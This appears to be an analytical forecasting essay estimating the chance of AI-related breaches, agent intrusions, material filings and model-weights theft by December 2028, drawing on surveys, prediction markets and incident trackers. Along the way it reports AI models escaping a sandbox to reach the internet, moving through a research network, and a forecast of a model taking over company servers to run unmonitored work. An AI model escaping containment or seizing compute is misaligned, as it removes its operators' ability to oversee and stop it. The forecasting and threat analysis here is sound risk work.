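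Willison also predicted that developers would solve sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of a computer or network, in 2026. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) later described how OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox. They could install software packages through an intermediary program, and they exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Sandboxing was therefore not solved for the most capable models by July, though Willison's prediction was mainly about ordinary users' computers.

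### Predictions of weights theft

In April 2025, a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a detailed scenario for the development of AI. In its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), China steals the weights of the leading American company's best model in early 2027. That date has not arrived, and a scenario describes one possible course of events without giving its probability.

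Dean supports the forecast with a poll taken at an AI security workshop in November 2024. Of the 27 people who answered, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model's weights from an American company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. Anyone who thought the chance was above 50% could agree, so the 78% agreement rate is not the group's estimate of the probability. People who attend such a workshop are also likely to take the threat more seriously than most.

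The public might not learn of such a theft in time to score the forecast. Dean expects the American government to find out within a month, but ten participants in a later workshop put the chance of that at 47% on average. Even if the government did find out, it could keep the theft secret.

Dean also argued that research secrets would be much easier to steal than weights, because an important idea fits in a few kilobytes while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. The record so far is consistent with this. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI code that reportedly included algorithmic secrets, but nobody has publicly confirmed that an outsider took a leading developer's weights.

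Another of Dean's estimates may have been too low. He put the chance that a leading company's best model would succeed in taking over part of the company's servers at under 1% in December 2025 and 1% in December 2026. Success meant controlling enough computing power to run unmonitored work, with staff unaware or unable to stop it without shutting the machines down. In July, OpenAI's models moved through its research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. It is unclear whether they controlled enough computing power to meet the definition, but they came closer than his estimate would suggest.

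The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a newer prediction with more conditions, that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model. A theft led by people or a partial copy would not count. The report, an annual review of the field, grades its predictions the following year.

Several of these forecasters profit from concern about security. Forrester and Gartner sell advice to companies, and Forrester recommended its own security framework alongside its prediction. The people who run Experian's breach-response business wrote its forecast, and Mandia is a partner in a fund that invests in security start-ups. A commercial interest gives forecasters a reason to publish alarming predictions and little reason to add a probability that others could score. It doesn't make a forecast wrong, though, and Mandia's timing was better than Willison's,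 who has no security product to promote.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasters on platforms such as Metaculus give probabilities for questions with written conditions, so outsiders can score the results. The Metaculus question *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) concerned OPT-175B, a language model whose weights Meta shared only with approved researchers. Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), is about an AI getting into systems outside the environment its operators gave it. A third, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm..."*, is about whether OpenAI's models copied any of the company's weights during the Hugging Face incident.

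Two more questions come from Manifold, where people bet with play money. *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* has a deadline of 2033. *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights* is the market mentioned earlier on whether one of four leading developers will disclose a theft of weights before 2027.

| Event | Forecast | When people made it | Result by 5 December 2026 |
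|---|---|---|---|
| Leak or hack makes OPT-175B public before 2023 | 1% | 2022 | Did not happen |
| AI independently gains unauthorised access before 2033 | 88% | By April 2025 | Appears to have happened |
| AI gains access outside its environment | Median date 10 July 2028 | By July 2025 | Appears to have happened by July 2026 |
| One of four developers discloses a theft of weights before 2027 | 41% | By May 2026 | No known disclosure |
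| Confirmation before 2027 that weights left OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident | 7% | By September 2026 | No known confirmation |

OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face two years before the median date forecast on Metaculus. Forecasters had put only a 25% chance on such an event by 30 January 2027, and it happened more than six months before then. If the intrusion by Anthropic's model in January 2026 counts, they were off by even more. But events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time, and only 14 people had made a forecast, so this is mild evidence that forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would gain these abilities.

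The 41% on Manifold looks too high. With about seven and a half months remaining, it implies a rate of roughly 0.85 disclosed thefts a year. That is close to the highest plausible rate, since nobody confirmed a theft after the start of 2023, and the market covers only four companies. A trading bot that commented on the market estimated 18%.

The 1% forecast for OPT-175B was correct, but it gave little warning of the LLaMA leak about two months after the deadline, although Meta had restricted both models in the same way. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system* covers weights stolen or leaked from a leading developer before 2030, so it doesn't depend on one model. Because it includes leaks, a "yes" would not necessarily mean that an outsider had broken in.

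### Attacks on American infrastructure

Older security predictions can be checked because their deadlines have passed. Black Hat, a large conference for security professionals, asked its attendees every year whether a successful cyberattack on US critical infrastructure would happen within two years. In Black Hat's *Portrait of an Imminent Cyberthreat* (2017), 20% of 580 respondents agreed strongly, 40% agreed somewhat and 10% disagreed. No consequential attack of this kind had succeeded by then, according to Nextgov's *Survey* (2017).

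The share who agreed rose from 69% in 2018 (Black Hat, *Where Cybersecurity Stands*) to 77% in 2019 (Black Hat) and 87% in 2020 (Black Hat, *Cyber Threats in Turbulent Times*).

Whether they were right depends on what counts as a successful attack on critical infrastructure. The US government's definition includes hospitals, food producers, banks and public buildings. Ransomware disrupted American hospitals and city governments during all four two-year periods, so on a loose reading every forecast came true.

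On a stricter reading, an attack counts only if it interrupts an essential service for a large part of the population. The clearest case is the May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which led the company to shut down a pipeline that carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. Some filling stations ran out. The attack came too late for the 2017 and 2018 forecasts, but well within the two years for the 2020 forecast. It also came within the two years for the 2019 forecast, with less than two months left, counting from the date Black Hat published the result.

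In February 2020 the US government disclosed that ransomware had led the operator of a natural gas compression facility to shut it down for about two days. If this borderline case counts, the 2018 forecast was also right.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. These results can illustrate it if we treat the share who agreed as a probability, though it isn't one, for the same reason as in the workshop poll. The outcome is 1 if a large disruption occurred within two years and 0 otherwise. The squared gap is (0.60 − 0)², or 0.36, for 2017 and (0.77 − 1)², or about 0.05, for 2019.

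| Survey | Agreed | Two years ended | Large disruption? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 60% | June 2019 | No | 0.36 |
| 2018 | 69% | May 2020 | No | 0.48 |
| 2019 | 77% | July 2021 | Yes | 0.05 |
| 2020 | 87% | April 2022 | Yes | 0.02 |

On the strict reading, the attendees' average score is about 0.23, where lower is better. That is barely better than the 0.25 someone would score by saying 50% every time. On the loose reading, where all four forecasts came true, the average is 0.08. The definition of the event therefore matters more here than the attendees' judgement. Four overlapping periods are also a tiny sample, and the two forecasts that came true on the strict reading depend on the same attack.

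The attendees also seem to have overestimated the risk to their own employers. In 2017, 67% thought it likely that their organisation would have to respond to a major breach within a year. If "likely" meant a chance of at least 50%, the average forecast was at least 33%. Cyentia found an annual rate of 24.5% for public incidents of any kind at Fortune 1000 companies, most of which are probably larger than the respondents' employers. But staff know about breaches that never become public, so the comparison is not conclusive. The share who thought a major breach likely was 59% in 2018 and 70% in 2020, so it did not rise steadily, unlike the share who expected an attack on infrastructure.

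### Major attacks and a "digital Pearl Harbor"

Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014) reports a canvass of internet experts. Elon University's *Networking everything magnifies vulnerabilities and dangers* records that they were asked whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would have caused "widespread harm" to a nation's security and capacity to defend itself. The researchers defined widespread harm as significant loss of life or losses of tens of billions of dollars. Next TV's *Pew* reports that 61% answered yes and 39% no, and notes that the canvass was not a random sample.

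The majority was probably wrong. The most destructive attack of the period was NotPetya, which began in Ukraine in 2017 and is usually estimated to have cost companies around the world about $10 billion. That is below "tens of billions", and the loss was spread across many countries. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen personnel records covering more than 21 million people. The theft damaged national security, but nobody has shown that it killed people or cost tens of billions. Years of industrial espionage might have cost that much in total, but the question was about a single major attack.

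The definition made this forecast much easier to score than Black Hat's. Without it, both NotPetya and the stolen personnel records could have counted as "widespread harm".

Warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor", a surprise cyberattack with consequences on the scale of a military one, date back to at least 1991, when the security writer Winn Schwartau used a similar phrase before the US Congress. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains, contaminate water supplies or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Neither man gave a date by which he expected such an attack.

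No cyberattack has done damage on that scale in the United States in the 35 years since Schwartau's testimony. At the 95% confidence level, this rules out a constant rate above about 8.5% a year (3 divided by 35). A rate of 2% a year is compatible with the record, since it would give about a 49% chance of 35 years without such an attack. The warnings may therefore have been reasonable descriptions of a danger, but anyone who took them to mean that an attack was imminent was wrong.

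The danger was real, though. In December 2015 attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Warnings can also make an attack less likely by prompting governments and companies to improve their defences. A record of failed warnings therefore doesn't show whether people prevented the danger or it was never likely.

### How accurate forecasters have been

Metaculus publishes its track record, and its users' combined forecasts have been fairly well calibrated over thousands of questions. Those questions cover politics, economics, science and many other subjects, so the overall result doesn't show how well calibrated the forecasts are for rare events in cybersecurity. The track record includes far fewer questions on cybersecurity, and the five in the table above are far too few to test calibration.

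More evidence exists on forecasts of what AI can do. *AI forecasting two years in* reviews forecasts, commissioned in 2021, of AI's scores on standard tests. A year later, the actual scores were at the extreme upper end of the ranges forecasters had given.

Forecasts for 2025 were better, except on hacking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with the year-end results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. For OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. For Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, the median was 62% and the result was 82%. Dean had forecast 80% on Cybench for December 2025, though for a company's best internal model under somewhat different rules.

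Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The leaders' predictions would have done well if readers had taken "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

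Todd includes his own errors. He expected faster progress than most people did, but still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

This evidence is about progress in AI, which is only one factor in how many breaches happen. An attacker also has to want to use the new ability, find a weak victim and succeed, and someone has to report AI's part in the breach. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos told Axios, in response to Mandia's prediction, that criminals might already be able to carry out such attacks but had little reason to bother, because simpler methods earned them plenty of money.

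AI models are now good forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, they had outperformed the median member of the public on the ForecastBench test by October 2025, though professional forecasters were still ahead. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed enough that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicted the best AI forecasters would match the best people in about six months. Even good forecasters, human or AI, need a clear definition of the event and a record of past cases, and AI breaches often lack both.

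### Repeated alarms and slow updating

Security forecasters can keep predicting a disaster that doesn't come, or make the opposite mistake and keep an old estimate after conditions have changed.

Repeated predictions of an attack are hard to discredit because one of them eventually comes true. Suppose a certain kind of attack happens at random once every ten years on average, and every January someone predicts one "within two years". Each prediction has about an 18% chance of coming true, so the forecaster will be wrong about four times out of five. But after each attack, the forecaster can point to a recent prediction that was right.

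A run of failed predictions is also poor evidence that the danger has passed. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, in an essay Willison recommends, argues that people come to accept unsafe practices because nothing bad has happened to them yet. If he is right, each year without an incident makes them more careless and may raise the risk. Close calls such as the Amazon Q case, in which only the attacker's own mistake prevented damage, are better evidence of the danger.

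The opposite error is easiest to make when capabilities jump. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that tests published before the breach had already shown that leading models could carry out such an attack. Models had found unknown flaws in real software, and the UK's AI Security Institute had watched two of them take over a realistic simulation of a company network, a task that would take human experts several days. Anyone relying on estimates from 2025 would have missed this change in capabilities. However, Epoch AI published its argument the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and it acknowledges that the details would have been hard to predict.

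The Black Hat attendees raised their estimates after two of their forecasts failed on the strict reading, and their next two came true. Someone who looked only at the failures would have lowered the estimate just before the Colonial Pipeline attack, even though the growth of ransomware was a good reason to raise it. Repeating a failed prediction is therefore reasonable if the forecaster can name new evidence for it, such as more attackers or more exposed systems.

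Whether a forecast is more likely to be too low or too high depends on the event. Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do, so an old estimate for *AI agent as intruder* is probably too low. The available forecasts for *weights theft* seem more likely to be too high, since Manifold's traders put the chance of a disclosure at 41% although no case had ever been confirmed. A *material AI breach* also depends on decisions by lawyers and executives, which faster progress in AI does not directly change.

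Freely available models could change this situation before the end of 2028. Epoch AI thinks that the strongest hacking models had mostly helped defenders up to July 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic restricted who could use them for hacking. Epoch AI cites estimates that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was four to seven months behind Anthropic's models at hacking. With a similar lag, criminals would have the hacking abilities of mid-2026's leading models by early 2027. But Epoch AI cautions that catching up could take longer this time, because those models were an unusually large advance.

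## A worked estimate for the two years to December 2028

The simplest forecast for 2027 and 2028 assumes that they will resemble 2025 and 2026. Suppose that n incidents meeting a definition became public between 1 January 2025 and 5 December 2026, a period of 1.93 years. At the same rate, the number to expect in the next two years is m = 2n/1.93. If the incidents form a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive independently at a steady average rate, then

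P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−m).

| Qualifying incidents in 2025–26 (n) | Expected in the next two years (m) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 65% |
| 2 | 2.08 | 87% |
| 3 | 3.12 | 96% |
| 4 | 4.16 | 98% |
| 5 | 5.19 | 99.4% |

As n increases, the probability rises steeply at first and then hardly changes, so the difference between one and two qualifying incidents matters far more than the difference between four and five. The four filters should not be applied to n, because it counts only public incidents.

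### Any AI-related breach

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports of attacks in which the attacker used AI or credibly may have, lists 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. At the average rate over that period, about 274 more would follow in the next two years. If every attack counted as a breach, whatever the size of the victim, at least one breach in that time would be practically certain.

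Many of these attacks would not meet the definition, because they failed or hit small organisations. But even if only 1.1% of the reports describe a breach at a major company, m is 3 and the probability is 95%. The probability falls to 50% if the share is about 0.25%.

Counting only known cases at major companies gives a similar answer. At least five had separate causes: the tampering with Amazon Q, the Drift thefts, the espionage campaign that used Claude, the chain of breaches that led from Mercor to Claude Mythos, and a takeover of Instagram accounts through a Meta chatbot. A count of five gives a probability of 99.4%.

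The size threshold makes almost no difference here. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* (2026) describes how an intruder used a stolen login at a small AI company, Context AI, to reach the systems of Vercel, a web hosting company, in April 2026. A seller offered Vercel customers' credentials for $2 million. Investors valued Vercel at $9.3 billion in 2025, just under the threshold. Counting this breach would raise the probability from 99.4% to 99.8%.

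### AI system breached

The Instagram case became public in June 2026 and is the third clear example of this kind, after Amazon Q and Mythos. Meta's account-recovery chatbot linked attackers' email addresses to other people's accounts without checking who owned them. According to PointGuard AI, attackers took over up to 20,225 accounts. With three cases, the estimated probability is 96%.

A stricter reader might exclude Amazon Q because it harmed nobody, and the Instagram case because the attackers only asked the chatbot for something it should have refused. Excluding both leaves only Mythos and lowers the probability to 65%.

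A broader count might include McKinsey, the consulting firm. In March 2026 researchers disclosed that their AI agent had gained access to the firm's internal AI platform and reached 46.5 million chat messages. If McKinsey had not permitted the test, this is a fourth case and the probability is 98%. Dropping the size threshold would instead add two cases to the three clear ones, the DeepSeek database and a leak of login tokens from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The probability would then be 99.4%.

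PointGuard AI lists dozens of other entries for 2026, but most are flaws that researchers found in AI products, with no known intrusion. Counting them all in the formula would make a breach look more certain than the evidence supports.

### AI agent as intruder

The size threshold matters most for this definition. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 92 attacks in 2025 and 2026 in which the AI did attack work itself, and in 25 of those it ran on its own. With no size threshold, another breach of a company by an agent is nearly certain, because those 25 attacks alone imply about 27 more in two years.

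The espionage campaign is the one fairly clear case among major companies, and it counts only if the forecaster accepts Anthropic's word about victims it did not name. A rate based on that one case gives a probability of 65%, but a single event leaves the rate very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval corresponds to probabilities from 3% to 99.7%.

Three other cases are arguable: the agent at McKinsey, Cathedral's agents at Anthropic, and OpenAI's models in the company's own research network. If all three count, there are four cases and the probability is 98%.

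Some of the large campaigns of 2026 may also have hit a major company without anyone disclosing it. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who got into 14 companies with two commercial coding agents. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) covers the card thefts mentioned earlier, in which the agents also planted card-stealing code on retailers' websites. In the largest campaign, attackers targeted more than 1,200 websites and got into over 100 companies, sometimes for about $50 each, according to *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (Beinsure, 2026).

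These campaigns have more than 140 victims between them, but they count as three events in estimating the chance of at least one breach. If we assume that each victim had a 1% chance of being a major company, the chance that a campaign hit at least one major company would be 13% for the campaign with 14 victims, 24% for the one with 27 and 63% for the one with 100. These chances add up to one expected case. Adding the espionage campaign makes two, which gives an 87% probability of at least one breach. If the chance per victim were 0.1%, the three campaigns would add only 0.14 of a case and the probability would be 69%.

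More recent attacks are a reason to raise the estimate. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the country's first five confirmed attacks using AI agents succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, which are often large. In December the AI search company Perplexity, which investors valued at about $20 billion in 2025, blocked an agent that was looking for its cloud credentials. Related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). If the agent had succeeded at Perplexity, there would be a second clear case.

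A forecaster who counts only breaches of a named major company by a hostile attacker will find no past cases. The formula then gives zero, which is too low. The method used below for weights theft gives about 30%.

### Rising rates and clustering

Neither assumption behind the formula is quite true. The rate is probably not steady. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 5 attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024 and 80 for 2025, and the 2026 figure is on course for about 200. Attacks in which AI did the work itself rose faster, from 13 in 2025 to 79 in 2026. According to the site, its counts cover only what people noticed and wrote up, so part of the growth comes from increased attention. That attention also matters for a forecast about public breaches.

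If the rate starts at λ a year and grows by a factor of g each year, the expected number over two years is λ(g² − 1)/ln g, compared with 2λ at a constant rate. If the rate doubles each year, the expected number is 2.16 times the constant-rate figure.

Clustering has the opposite effect. The negative binomial formula used earlier, 1 − r^(−m/(r − 1)), allows for clustering through r, the variance of the counts divided by their mean. The table uses r = 3.5, the highest value found for large hacks up to 2017. This is a harsh test because that value came from much larger counts, and a few events picked at random from a clustered series are less clustered than the full series.

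| Definition and count | Steady and independent | Clustered | Doubling every year | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI-related breach (5) | 99.4% | 93% | over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| AI system breached (3) | 96% | 79% | 99.9% | 97% |
| AI agent as intruder (1) | 65% | 41% | 89% | 68% |

With these inputs, the two corrections almost cancel, partly by luck, so the simple formula is badly wrong only if incidents are heavily clustered and have also stopped growing.

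### Material AI breach

No filing has yet met this definition, so the estimate has to come from the number of material breaches major companies report each year (F) and the share of those reports in which a company names an AI system as target or cause (s). The expected number of qualifying reports over the two years is then m = 2Fs.

One company has already named an unapproved AI application in a filing (CB Financial Services, 2026), but the case doesn't count because nobody broke in and the company is far too small to be considered major.

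The rate at which major companies file is uncertain, mainly because few filers are large. If compliancehub.wiki's count of 29 companies covers the whole period since December 2023, companies of all sizes file about 12 times a year. Assuming that one in five of those filers is major gives a low estimate of 2.4 filings a year. The dated list of filings gives higher overall rates, with 14 companies in 2025 and a pace of 22 a year for 2026. About five of the 13 companies that reported material incidents between March and mid-August 2026 were major. Applying that share to the two higher rates gives between five and nine filings a year by major companies, and seven is a reasonable middle value. The high estimate is 12 a year, which is close to the pace of large companies' filings in the spring and summer of 2026.

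The chance of at least one *material AI breach* in two years is then:

| Filings a year by major companies | 1% name an AI system | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 5% | 13% | 21% |
| 7 | 13% | 34% | 50% |
| 12 | 21% | 51% | 70% |

The middle share of 3% is mostly a judgement. If major companies made up the same proportion of filers in earlier years, they have made about 20 of these filings since the rule took effect, and in none of them did a company name an AI system as the target or cause of a breach. Twenty filings are too few to distinguish a share of 1% from one of 5%, because even at 5% there would be a 36% chance of seeing no such case. Intruders seem to reach AI systems in a few per cent of breaches, and companies are connecting more of those systems to customer data, but lawyers can describe such a breach without using the word "AI".

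Repealing the disclosure rule would lower the estimate, but not to zero, since a voluntary report to investors still counts if it describes the breach as material. If a repeal halved the number of such reports in the second year, m would fall from 0.42 to 0.32 and the probability from 34% to 27%. In the *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, the trade associations also ask the SEC to drop the matching requirement for Form 6-K, which foreign companies listed in the United States use. The filing counts above are slightly too low because they leave out those companies.

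### Weights theft

In the four years from 2023 to 2026, nobody publicly confirmed that an outsider had stolen a leading developer's closed weights. Some recent near misses involved a model's outputs or reasoning instead. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move reasoning traces (a model's written working) from one model to another. That could make it cheaper to train a rival on OpenAI's output. In February, PointGuard AI recorded an attempt to extract the reasoning of Google's Gemini with more than 100,000 prompts. Both cases are closer to distillation than to weight theft.

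Forecasters usually treat the rate λ as unknown and spread belief over many possible values, because the best single guess from a record with no events is zero, which would imply that a theft is impossible. A gamma distribution is convenient for this. It gives each rate a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), where the shape a and the number of years b describe the prior, which is what the forecaster believed before looking at the record.

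Seeing k events in T years multiplies each weight by λ^k × e^(−Tλ). The result is another gamma distribution, with shape a + k and b + T in place of b. For any given rate, the chance of no event in the next t years is e^(−tλ). Averaging this over the updated distribution and subtracting from 1 gives

P(at least one) = 1 − ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^(a + k).

Here T is 4, t is 2 and k is 0. If the forecaster has no earlier evidence, b is also 0, and the formula becomes 1 − (2/3)^a. A shape of 1 makes all rates equally plausible at the start, including absurdly high ones, and gives 33%. A shape of 0.5, known as the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on low rates and gives 18%.

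The prior matters so much when k is 0 because the exponent is a + k, so doubling a doubles the exponent. When there are events to count, they outweigh the prior. For *AI system breached*, with three cases in 1.93 years, the two shapes give 92% and 94%.

The remaining inputs are also open to argument:

| Change to the Jeffreys calculation | Chance of a confirmed theft by December 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
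| Forecaster expected one theft every ten years before seeing the record (b = 5) | 10% |
| Only 2025 and 2026 count as relevant (T = 2) | 29% |
| The danger grows by 20% a year | 26% |
| The danger doubles every year | 51% |

The last figure is high because, if the danger doubles every year, the early years were so safe that their quiet record is weak evidence about 2028. There is no direct evidence that the danger is growing that fast. Attackers are getting better tools and the weights are becoming more valuable, but developers are also spending more to guard them. A middle estimate of 20% allows for a modest rise in the danger.

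A single confirmed theft would raise the estimate sharply. With k at 1 and everything else the same, the Jeffreys prior gives 46% and a prior with shape 1 gives 56%.

### Estimates for any major company

The ranges below are judgements based on the calculations above, not confidence intervals. They allow for chance and for disagreement about which cases count.

| Definition | Estimate | Range | Input that moves it most |
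|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI-related breach | 99% | 93% to over 99.9% | How strongly incidents cluster |
| AI system breached | 95% | 65% to 99% | Whether Amazon Q and the Instagram chatbot count |
| AI agent as intruder | 85% | 30% to 98% | Whether unnamed victims count |
| Material AI breach | 35% | 5% to 70% | How often filings name an AI system |
| Weights theft | 20% | 10% to 50% | The prior and the assumed trend |

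For *material AI breach*, the filing rate and the AI share affect the result equally, since both vary fivefold in the table. Anyone can count filings, but the AI share will remain a guess until several large companies have named AI.

### One named company

The probabilities are much lower for a company chosen in advance. Let p be its yearly chance of a public security incident and s the share of such incidents that would qualify. Its chance of avoiding every kind of incident for two years is (1 − p)². If only the share s counts, the exponent shrinks in proportion, so

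P = 1 − (1 − p)^(2s).

For *any AI-related breach*, s is the product of three numbers. About 75% of incidents are breaches, the midpoint of the earlier range of 50% to 100%. About 20% of breaches involve AI, the middle value from the earlier estimate. Perhaps 30% of the public accounts of those breaches would mention the AI involvement, a figure invented for the four-filter example. The product is 0.045. For *AI system breached*, the 20% becomes 5%, so s is about 0.011.

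| Company's annual revenue | Yearly chance of an incident | Any AI-related breach in two years | AI system breached in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 11% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 23% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| More than $100 billion | 32% | 3.4% | 0.9% |

These results depend most on AI's share of breaches. For a company in the smallest group, raising that share from 5% to 50% raises the chance of *any AI-related breach* from 0.3% to 2.6%. The yearly rates are upper bounds, and using the lower bound of 6.6% for the same group would reduce the estimate from 1.1% to 0.6%.

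The table uses revenue alone. The company's industry ought to matter too, but Cyentia Institute's figures for it conflict. One chart gives manufacturers an 11.2% yearly chance of an incident and financial firms 6.8%, while another shows financial firms about 40% more likely than manufacturers to have one.

Applied to the Fortune 1000, most of which have revenue below $10 billion, these rates imply about 16 public AI-related breaches every two years, compared with the five counted above for major companies worldwide. The list of five is certainly incomplete, but the gap suggests that public accounts name AI less than 30% of the time. If so, the true figures for *any AI-related breach* could be as low as about a third of those in the table. The estimate for *AI system breached* is closer to the record, with about four cases implied and three found.

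For the two rarer kinds of breach that could hit any large company, dividing the expected number of breaches evenly among 1,000 companies gives a rough estimate of each company's risk. Two expected breaches by agents give a risk of 0.2% per company, if every breach has one victim. The middle estimate for *material AI breach* gives about 0.04%.

The estimate for a leading AI developer is very different. The Manifold market on disclosed thefts of weights covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI, a convenient group because the market's creator chose it without regard to the incidents counted here. Two of the three clear cases of *AI system breached*, Mythos and the Instagram chatbot, happened at these companies. Two cases in 7.7 company-years is a rate of 0.26 per company per year, which gives any one of the four a 40% chance over two years. With only two cases, the 95% confidence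 interval runs from 6% to 85%.

Even fewer companies are at risk of weights theft. If six developers have closed models that an outsider would go to such trouble to steal, and they share the 20% risk equally and independently, each has just under a 4% chance of having its weights stolen.
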